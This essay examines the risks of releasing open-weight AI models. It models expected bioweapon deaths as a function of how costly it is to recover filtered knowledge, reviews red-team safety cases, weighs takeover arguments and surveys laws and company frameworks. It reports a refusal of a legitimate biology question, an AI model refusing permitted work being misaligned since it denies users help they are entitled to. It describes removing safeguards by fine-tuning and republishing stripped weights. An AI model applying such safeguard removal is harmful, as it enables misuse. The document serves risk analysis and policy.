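Start by sorting possible attackers into groups by how much each could spend on a recovery attack. The expected number of extra deaths a year is then:

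H(c) = Σ n_i · a_i · r_i(c) · U_i · D

Here c is the recovery cost, n_i is the number of people or organisations in group i, and a_i is the chance that each of them attempts an attack in a given year. The chance that one who tries recovers the knowledge is r_i(c). U_i is the marginal uplift the knowledge then gives, and D is the number of deaths if an attack succeeds.

Every number in this table is invented, and so is the value of D, 1 million deaths:

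| Budget for recovery | Number in the group | Chance that each tries in a year | Chance of recovery, if affordable | Marginal uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.2 points |
| $1 million | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 80% | 1 point |
| $100 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.5 points |

The poorest group makes one attempt a year on average. Half of its attempts recover the knowledge, which raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, so this group accounts for 1,000 expected deaths a year. The same calculation gives 800 for the middle group and 50 for the richest.

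If recovery costs $100, all three groups can pay, and the total is 1,850 deaths a year. At $100,000, the poorest group can no longer pay, and the total falls to 850. At $10 million, only the richest group can pay, and the total falls to 50.

Raising the recovery cost improves protection only if it excludes attackers who could afford the lower cost. If no attacker has a budget between $2,000 and $900,000, a safeguard that costs $2,000 to undo protects as well as one that costs $900,000. Real budgets don't leave such a wide gap, but raising the cost tenfold may still exclude almost nobody else.

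The chance that people try and the number of deaths, D, have more influence, because they multiply the whole result and nobody knows either well. Raising the recovery cost from $100 to $10 million cuts expected deaths 37-fold, but if D could be anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million, expected deaths could vary 100-fold. If people were ten times less likely to try, a model with a $100 recovery cost would cause 185 expected deaths a year, fewer than the 850 for a model with a $100,000 recovery cost under the original assumption.

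### What experts put into such a model

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated these quantities for individuals, or groups of up to five, who try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. His model multiplies the number of people who have the education and money by the chances that they could do the laboratory work, get past practical obstacles such as the police, want to try, and cause an epidemic, and then by the number of deaths. It has no term for recovery cost.

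Without AI help, he puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year, or 2,000 expected deaths. He then supposes that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and helps them plan. These assumptions raise the chance to about 1% a year and expected deaths to 14,000. He assumes more uplift than the 2025 laboratory trial of novices found.

In this scenario, the number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are not specialists, and Righetti assumes that non-specialists are less likely to try. Some evidence suggests that very few capable people try. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

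The inputs also reinforce each other. In Righetti's simulations, raising only science graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only the share who attempt an attack, to one in a million, leaves them below 33,000. Doing both takes them above 100,000. If news of a helpful model also makes biological attacks more attractive, an estimate that accounts only for the uplift will be far too low.

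Righetti's 90% interval for the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, a 250-fold range. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records gave a median of 8,000, with a similarly wide interval. They had seen his estimates first, so their rough agreement with him is weaker evidence than it would be if they had made their estimates independently.

The Forecasting Research Institute kept participants in a larger survey from seeing any such estimate. In that survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. They raised it to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, then lowered it to 0.4% if the leading models were closed and guarded against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA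 to screen their orders. Because the 0.4% scenario assumes closed weights, it can't show how much screening alone would help after an open release.

These estimates are good enough to show that the danger deserves attention, but too uncertain to set a minimum recovery cost in dollars. Righetti's uncertainty about expected deaths is several times larger than the effect of raising the recovery cost from $100 to $10 million in the invented example.

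### When one attacker pays for everyone

In the simple model, each attacker pays for recovery separately. In practice, whoever restores the knowledge can publish the altered weights, and everyone else can then download them without paying for recovery. A high recovery cost therefore stops the poorest attackers only until someone publishes such weights.

Suppose that m people or organisations can afford the recovery, including many with no wish to hurt anyone, and that each has a chance s per year of doing it and publishing the result. The chance that a public copy exists after t years is:

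q = 1 − (1 − s)^(m·t)

Take s to be 1 in 1,000, another invented number, and assume that anyone who downloads a public copy gets the knowledge. The expected deaths per year become:

| Recovery cost | Every attacker pays | With publication, after 1 year | With publication, after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1,850 | 3,050 | 3,050 |
| $100,000 | 850 | 3,050 | 3,050 |
| $10 million | 50 | about 340 | about 1,950 |

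The $100,000 safeguard now achieves nothing. 10,100 parties can afford the recovery, so one of them will almost certainly publish a working copy within a year. The total is higher than for the $100 safeguard without publication, because people who would have failed at the recovery can download that copy. The $10 million safeguard delays publication but loses most of its value within ten years.

People publish altered models when altering them is cheap. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed, each repackaged 2.4 times on average, so copies survive if the original disappears. But removing refusals costs very little, so this doesn't show that someone who had spent $10 million recovering dangerous knowledge would give the result away.

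A high recovery cost can therefore still protect people if those able to pay it have reasons to keep the result to themselves. A government would probably want to keep its advantage, and a large company would fear lawsuits. But a single idealist, or an employee who leaks the file, is enough to make the result public. If 100 parties can pay, keeping the chance of publication below 10% over five years requires each to have less than about a 1 in 4,700 chance of publishing per year.

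The condition also would not stop a rich attacker who keeps the weights private. Righetti cites an estimate that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. The cult could have afforded even the $10 million recovery.

Every user still has to pay to run a very large model, but that cost keeps out the poorest attackers only until someone sells them access or compresses the model into a cheaper one.

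#### A threshold that has to last

Recovery also gets cheaper every year. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates how much recovery must cost today to stay above $10,000 for three years. If only chips improve, by a factor of 1.4 a year, $27,000 is enough. If training methods also improve at the rate Epoch AI has estimated, costs fall 4.2-fold a year and recovery must cost about $700,000 today. The 4.2-fold rate comes from training models from scratch, and nobody has shown that recovery gets cheaper as fast.

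The price of training a replacement model caps any recovery cost, and that price is falling too. Evo 2, the DNA model, cost an estimated $10 million to train. If that price fell 4.2-fold a year, it would reach $100,000 in a little over three years.

A threshold of $10,000 may be too low even if it lasts. Anyone who wants to use the knowledge must also pay for a laboratory, and Righetti estimates that the necessary equipment costs between $10,000 and $100,000. An attacker who can afford that might not be deterred by another $10,000.

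### A safety case that needs the developer in control

Researchers have worked out how to estimate risk from the difficulty of defeating a safeguard in more detail for models that stay on a company's servers than for models whose weights are released. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could do this as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

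The developer first pays a red team, people hired to attack the system, to get answers to a set of harmful requests. This yields a curve relating the time they spend to the number of requests they get answered. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost a real attacker, then puts the result into a risk model:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after t months of work, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. Safeguards leave the attacker's plan unchanged but make it take longer. If a plan needs r answers from the model and getting past the safeguards for all of them takes E(r) months, the attacker needs t + E(r) months to reach the same chance of success they would have reached in t months without safeguards.

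The delay reduces risk because people give up. Righetti estimates that about 32% of attackers who put in at least one month would continue for three months, and 16% for six. On those figures, a safeguard that stretched a three-month plan to six months would halve the number of people who completed it.

Clymer and colleagues limit the argument to novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer keeps testing after launch and promises to correct any dangerous change within a month. In an example simulation, a method that defeated all the safeguards took three months to push risk over the limit, so the one-month deadline was short enough.

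Several steps of this argument fail once the weights are public:

| Step | Model on the developer's servers | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stay in place | The developer controls them | Any user can remove them |
| Evasion costs every attacker time | Bans and daily repairs keep forcing attackers to start again | One person's work serves everyone |
| The red team is better than the attackers | It has to outperform novices | It has to match the most capable person willing to publish |
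| The developer forecasts risk a month ahead | A month is enough time to intervene | The forecast must cover the model's whole useful life |
| The developer corrects the danger | It repairs the safeguards or restricts access | It can't change existing copies |

In the notation above, the first attacker incurs E(r) once, and it is roughly zero for everyone after that. The developer must then compare the risk from the model without safeguards with the risk from no model. The difference is the marginal uplift of the stripped model. Estimates of how many people try, how long they persist and how much damage they could do are still useful, but the safeguards no longer affect the calculation.

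Clymer and colleagues did not design their argument for public weights, and they call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They also leave out the possibility that open models offset some of their danger by making society more resilient.

### What open release is worth

How much harm is acceptable depends on the benefits of releasing the weights. Open weights let researchers retrain a model in any way they like, examine its internal activity and study a version that never refuses. Few companies otherwise offer this kind of access. Most of the recovery experiments described earlier required open weights.

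Open weights also spread power. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that users can own an AI system only if its weights are open. With closed models, a company decides what its customers may do. If most work comes to depend on AI, Alexander thinks this could decide whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". In 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. Many of them sell chips, hosting or services that open models make more valuable, but their financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

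People who defend computer systems can use an open model to examine private code that they aren't allowed to send to an outside company. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes this as one of the most credible near-term uses, along with sorting possible flaws before a stronger model analyzes them. Using an open model saves less money than it seems to, because defenders must pay for their own computing and engineering and for checking false alarms.

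Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends partly on who could get similar help elsewhere. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) assigns each group a rate λ of finding a substitute for a withheld model. If the model would add q to a group's abilities, the expected gain at time t from releasing it immediately, compared with withholding it, is q · e^(−λt). Under the paper's assumed baseline rates, the gain after one year is about 39% of q for sophisticated attackers, 50% for defenders, and nearly all of q for opportunists with no other source.

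Withholding a model can delay defenders more than the most dangerous attackers, but it delays casual misusers most. Commey compares controlled access, early access for defenders, open release with safeguards and open release with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. In Commey's model, safeguards can deter opportunists even if they are removable. That is less plausible when an opportunist can download a copy whose safeguards someone else has already removed.

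Guarding a subject that doctors and attackers both study can already hinder legitimate work. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Constantinides and Quick asked several models about a method for removing human cells from patient samples before sequencing the microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, for $0.99 or less each, and Quick, a molecular biologist, gave the best two answers 85%. The older Claude Opus 5 got 75%. This was one question with one judge.

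A strict recovery standard could remove some of that benefit. If a developer filters out biology to meet the standard, the open model may contain too little biological knowledge to help a hospital laboratory. The laboratory could afford to restore that knowledge at the prices found so far. If recovery really cost $10 million, neither the hospital nor an amateur attacker could afford it.

### Accepting deaths now to reduce a larger risk

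Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that the benefits of releasing model weights might outweigh even a very large number of deaths. He guessed that releasing models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping them closed and well guarded.

Most of that figure comes from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. Multiplying 0.1% by 30 million gives only 30,000 deaths a year, so his total requires a noticeably higher chance or some much worse pandemics. His total is about eight times the increase Righetti estimated, although Righetti counted only lone attackers and very small groups.

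Greenblatt still thinks release is probably better on balance, because he is more worried about AI systems escaping human control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI dangers at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights could reduce the risk of takeover by helping safety researchers outside AI companies and showing the public what AI can do.

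Twenty percent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so a year of open release would make up for 100,000 deaths if it reduced that expected toll by one part in 16,000. The argument can therefore succeed even if the benefit to safety research is slight. Its main weakness is that an equally small increase in the danger would add another 100,000 expected deaths, and nobody can measure an effect that small. Greenblatt accepts that open models could increase the danger, for example by helping outside researchers make AI more capable.

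He would not campaign for such releases, which he describes as a "large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, but he thinks people worried mainly about takeover should not campaign against them either. He wants developers to filter out virology data and to press for screening of DNA orders. He would expect much less benefit from open release if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. He would consider the releases harmful if the later dangers were under control.

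Readers challenged Greenblatt's estimates of both the benefits and the risks. One replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and worked mostly with much smaller ones. If so, developers could release small models with virology filtered out and keep most of the research benefit. Greenblatt agreed that this was uncertain but expected large models to become more useful as the tools improved. Another reader pointed out that terrorists rarely choose the most destructive methods already available to them. Greenblatt answered that a few moderately competent attempts would be enough, and that one widely reported attack could inspire others. A third reader thought that 0.1% was too low.

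The argument also holds only for models below a certain level of capability. Greenblatt expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or survive and copy themselves without human help. Open-weight models have improved greatly since he wrote, so anyone who relies on his conclusion now must first show that the model in question is below both limits.

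#### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander also advises against fighting open release in advance, but for a different reason. Governments rarely act until a disaster happens, and then they act strongly. He argues that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that the first few deaths will bring a ban. Serious hacking would probably bring a ban even sooner.

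He raises the best objection himself, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small disaster first to serve as a warning. Righetti's estimates make this a serious worry for engineered viruses. Righetti puts the chance that a lone attacker releases one at about 1% a year, which gives only about a 2% chance of such a warning in two years. Cruder attacks are more common and might still prompt governments to act.

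A ban would also come too late for models already released. It would work only if the model behind the small disaster couldn't cause a large one and no better model was already public. Otherwise the ban would stop only the next release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns for similar reasons that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

### Whether a small chance of catastrophe can be traded at all

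In an expected-harm model, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people counts the same as 1,000 certain deaths. Governments make similar trade-offs when they set safety rules. Righetti uses an official US value of about $8.75 million per life to put the 12,000 extra deaths in his estimate at roughly $100 billion a year. Refusing every such trade-off would be hard to defend, because it would also forbid publishing a lot of ordinary biology.

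But the average depends heavily on the events we know least about. Righetti compares studies of past epidemics, and most of their estimates of the average death toll fall between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. So whether a release looks acceptable can depend on a guess about one extreme event.

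The risk from a release also continues for as long as the model is useful. A 1% chance of catastrophe per year becomes nearly 10% over ten years, and the developer can't withdraw the weights if things start to go badly. Commey adds a separate penalty for releases that nobody can recall, but anyone using the calculation has to choose both the size of that penalty and the value of avoiding a catastrophe.

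Most of the people who would die in a pandemic would also have had no say in the release, and many would have gained little from it. Greenblatt thinks a company would be behaving aggressively if it decided on the release alone, and that an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, should make the decision.

It seems reasonable to set a limit on the risk of the worst outcomes instead of weighing them against benefits like other harms. Cheaper software and quicker answers can justify some ordinary harm, but not a disaster from which society never recovers. A regulator could refuse releases that push the chance of such a disaster above a fixed level, and weigh harms against benefits for the rest. This rule doesn't settle Greenblatt's case, because he believes that keeping the weights closed also increases the chance of catastrophe.

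## What laws and company policies require before release

None of the main laws in force in December 2026, and none of the company policies described below, sets a minimum difficulty for recovering dangerous knowledge or specifies the attacker's budget in a test. A few of them require developers to consider fine-tuning, and several measure danger against what people can already find or download.

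### The European Union's duties for open models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further than any other law in force. It exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open licence from some paperwork, unless the model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the earlier formula, a model that uses 41 billion parameters for each token, as Inkling does, would exceed that threshold after training on about 41 trillion tokens.

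Developers of these models must test them with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks, and reduce the dangers they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but withdrawing an open-weight model would stop only the official downloads.

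The EU may be loosening its approach. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in September, in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, that the EU had just agreed to scale back a similar system of testing and outside assessment.

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show compliance. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Mistral signed, and Meta refused.

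The code's safety chapter requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives fine-tuning attacks as one example of such pressure. The robustness required depends partly on how the developer distributes the model, so an open release should have to pass a harder test than a hosted one. Testers measuring dangerous abilities must also try as hard to elicit them as a realistic misuser would.

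Together, these provisions would support a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. But each developer chooses its own acceptable risk levels and justifies them to the regulator. One company could plan for a hobbyist with $500 and another for a start-up with $1 million, and both could argue that they had complied.

#### Comparison with models already on the market

The code lets a developer do less work, for instance by skipping outside evaluators, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already on the market. The new model must score no higher than the reference on the relevant tests, apart from a negligible margin, and must not differ from it in ways that could foreseeably raise the risk. This is stricter than the marginal-risk arguments developers have made for their own releases, because it leaves almost no room for scores to rise from one model to the next. A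 closed model would rarely qualify as the reference for an open one, since publishing the weights raises the risk.

The code's security rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. That is reasonable, because a thief would gain little by stealing it, but it means that each stronger open release exempts more closed models.

#### Who answers for a modified copy

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Recovery attacks use far less. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues on their filtered biology models used about 0.06% of the original training computing. At the chip prices used earlier, a person could spend about $11 million retraining a model at the 10²⁵ threshold before taking on those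 duties.

The one-third rule makes sense for a small company that adapts a model for its customers. But it leaves the original developer solely responsible for guarding against the recovery of dangerous knowledge, which requires foreseeing what others will do with the model.

### How marginal risk entered American policy

In a 2024 report on open weights, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, brought into official US policy the idea of marginal risk, the risk that publishing weights adds to those from closed models and older technology. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time, but did not rule out future ones.

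NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence about capabilities, risks and benefits, compare it with thresholds to be set later, and change its policy when the risks became significant enough. Part of that evidence would be the gap between open and closed models, which Epoch AI and others now measure in months.

Its comparison also differs from that of OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, which compared mainly with existing open-weight models. A model can add very little to what people can do with those models and still add a good deal to what they could do with a closed model whose owner screens requests.

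#### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A model with Inkling's 41 billion active parameters would need about 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion. The token figure is only a guide because reinforcement learning compute also counts, but efficient open-weight models could easily stay below 10²⁶ operations.

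The California and New York laws mainly require disclosure. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. The developer sets its own risk thresholds. New York's legislature first passed a version that would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law followed California's approach.

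CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. A company can meet such a requirement with a weak framework, as long as it follows the framework.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two state laws with a federal draft from June 2026. The draft defines frontier developers as only those companies with revenue above $50 million, whereas the state laws put some duties on developers of any size. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore publish a very capable model without falling under the federal rules.

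The draft is also broader because it drops the state laws' requirement that a catastrophe arise from a single incident. It could therefore cover harm that builds up as many people misuse the same released model.

### Reviews by the executive branch

Executive Order 14409 set up a classified government assessment of frontier models, but the overall approach remains voluntary, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. In practice, it seems less voluntary than that suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing" what the Trump administration already does. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

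The assessment is classified, so outsiders can't tell what result would lead the government to object, or whether its testers remove a model's safeguards before testing it.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* discusses a common objection to including open models in the review. People can remove an open model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes, so the version the government approves is not the one a criminal will use. In the article's example, Andrew Yoon, research director of the non-profit CivAI, told an altered Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked for help, and the model answered.

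The objection applies to a test of the published version, but not to a test of a version whose safeguards the testers have already removed, as OpenAI's testers had with gpt-oss. Yoon's example also shows why counting answers is not enough, since a model can answer such a question incorrectly.

### Bills that would let the government stop a release

Congress has tried several times in 2026 to set legal rules for model releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

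In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked to the press. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would leave the government with less legal power to stop a dangerous release than it has now.

Targeted News Service reports that Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November and that three House members released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act at about the same time. Hashim and colleagues report that all three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

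#### Who tests, and what a model has to pass

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government hasn't written those standards yet, so they may or may not include a test of how hard dangerous knowledge is to recover.

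The Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly three to ten months, so models as capable as today's best closed ones would probably be downloadable well before the standards applied. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. If that continues, the length will grow about tenfold over those 18 months.

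The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, and independent organisations would do the testing. This kind of licensing suits open weights because the decision comes before publication, when release can still be stopped. The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

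#### What the FRONTIER Act's definitions do to open weights

The requirements in the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, depend heavily on the bill's definitions. Trahan's revision may change those definitions.

The July text defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One way a model can create that risk is by giving help with a weapon when that help is "not publicly available". The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). California's law has the same exclusion.

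The exclusion covers information that a chatbot repeats from a library book, but not information available only from another company's chatbot. Under the exclusion, a series of AI releases therefore can't gradually make dangerous information part of the accepted baseline. But the phrase "not publicly available" has no such limit, so a developer could still argue that help from a downloadable model is public. A court would have to decide between the two readings.

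The text also defines a risk as acceptable when the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This test depends on estimates of expected harm, which are uncertain. With an interval as wide as Righetti's, two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Releasing weights is one of the bill's examples of a "substantial modification". A developer that first offers a model as a service would therefore have to report on the model's risks again before or when it publishes the weights. Mistral and Moonshot both released models in this order in 2026. The new report would have to include the results of each risk assessment under the developer's own framework, though the developer could redact parts of the report.

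The bill requires much less of people who later modify a model. Only a company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must write a safety framework. Independent verification applies only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, so someone who spends $50 undoing a filter would have neither duty.

Developers would also have to report any "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours of learning about it. It is unclear which modifications count as unauthorized when anyone can download and change the weights. Every copy with its safeguards removed might count if the licence forbids removing them, but none would if the licence allows it.

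#### Keeping the test up to date

The July text deals with obsolete tests more directly than most rules do. A verifier must explain how its methods will keep pace with changes in technology. The regulator must be able to revoke the verifier's licence if those methods become obsolete, or if models it approved turn out to be unacceptably risky. The second ground does not apply if the verifier spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. A verifier would therefore have a financial reason to look for new recovery attacks.

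However, the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would become outdated, because the regulator could raise it but not lower it. Epoch AI's estimate, quoted earlier, implies that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the bill would not cover the newer model.

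An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, treats modification more broadly. It defines developers to include anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use, and it explicitly counts open-source release as deployment. The bill could apply to a company that sells access to a model stripped of its safeguards, but it would do little about an anonymous person who uploads one.

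### Whether such rules would end open release

If a regulator judges a model by what an attacker could turn it into, safeguards inside the weights count for very little. A hosted model with dangerous knowledge can still pass because its owner controls access, but an open model can pass only if it is less capable in the dangerous subject. Critics of these bills object that this standard would gradually end open release for the most capable models, even if the sponsors don't intend it.

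When the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act announced their outline, they had not addressed how hard dangerous knowledge must be to recover before a model's weights are released. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, does not mention open weights. The closest it comes is Jacobs's description of the emergency power as "targeted", for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Don Beyer, another sponsor, invited further comments on the text.

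A narrow emergency power would not affect most open releases. Open developers have more reason to worry about the bill's ordinary standards, whose effect depends on how the government writes them. A standard for biology alone would not stop a model that is excellent at coding and poor at virology. A standard for hacking would be much harder to meet, because the skills that make a model good at software also help it find security flaws. Moonshot's attempt to remove data on hacking while keeping coding skill tests whether a developer can separate the two.

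The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If that liability continued after a stranger retrained the model, few companies could insure an open release, but if it ended with the first modification, it would rarely apply to the altered copies that do the damage.

Another weakness is that these bills would bind mainly companies that do business in the United States. The most capable open-weight models in late 2026 come from China, so a rule that stopped only American releases would barely change the baseline.

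### What export controls can reach

The US government can already use export controls to cut off access to a model quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

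A developer could not obey such an order after publishing the weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks from open-weight models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

The obvious time to control an American model is before its weights are published. Putting weights on the internet makes them available to every foreign person at once, so a licence requirement like the one for Mythos 5 would amount to a ban on open release. After publication there is little left to control, and US export rules generally exempt software and technology that anyone can already obtain.

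A rule the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 shows how that exemption interacts with the baseline. It would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, so each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from the controls. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

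The main way to constrain a foreign model is to restrict the computing used to train it. Limits on advanced chips can delay the next large model and the rise in the baseline that would come with it. They do almost nothing to prevent people from recovering dangerous knowledge from a released model, because recovery needs so little computing.

### China's official guidance

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to the public inside the country. In 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee published supporting technical requirements, which say a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought not to answer. This test measures how a hosted service behaves, so it doesn't show what a fine-tuned copy of the model would do.

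The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses dangerous knowledge more directly. Its first version, from September 2024, advises developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from training text. The second version, a year later, warns that extremists could obtain knowledge of such weapons through AI, especially from models that can also retrieve documents. Both versions discuss how flaws in one model can spread to models built on it.

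This amounts to official support for data filtering. But the framework is guidance, and it doesn't recommend that developers retrain a filtered model to see how quickly the knowledge returns. The most specific Chinese work on that question is the joint document by Concordia AI and Z.AI, which has no legal force.

### The tests in company policies

Companies fill most of the gaps in these laws with their own thresholds. The wording of these thresholds can have legal effect, because California penalises large developers for breaking their published frameworks, though not for setting their thresholds too high.

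#### OpenAI

In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the High threshold for biology and chemistry depends on "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. This baseline doesn't rise with each new release.

The framework also assumes that an attacker has removed the safeguards, so testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, they should also fine-tune that version. Of the company policies discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring a recovery test, and it led to the attack on gpt-oss. However, the framework does not set a budget for the fine-tuning.

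OpenAI's policy also contains an exception based on marginal risk. If another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements for High models, though the definition of High stays the same. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

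In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules, including common testing protocols, independent assessment and checks for misalignment before release. Most of the requests that Stanciuc lists concern how a developer's own systems behave, and none deals specifically with what a user could do with downloaded weights.

#### Meta

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 has two risk levels that would stop a release. A model is Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario that Meta can't prevent if it releases the model as planned. Meta would then halt development. A model is High if it gives significant uplift towards such a scenario without enabling it fully. Meta would then keep the model in-house until it had reduced the risk.

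The word "uniquely" makes the strictest category depend on marginal risk. Once one model can enable the scenario, a second model with the same ability no longer does so uniquely, even though it gives attackers another model to work with. Meta's testers consider how the model will be released and what tools an attacker might add to it, so the tests partly assume an attack. But the policy doesn't specify how much retraining a model must withstand.

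#### Google DeepMind

Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models but not those of Gemini. In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets an alert level for models that help actors with low to medium resources and so cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model that reaches this level needs an approved safety case before general release.

The framework treats theft of the weights as a serious danger partly because a thief could remove the safeguards. Anyone could do the same if the weights were published, so a safety case that relied on removable safeguards could not support an open release. The threshold itself includes no test for open releases.

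#### Amazon and xAI

Amazon's 2025 Frontier Model Safety Framework sets its threshold at "material uplift" that would let a non-expert "reliably" produce and use a weapon of mass destruction. The uplift must exceed what other publicly available research or tools provide.

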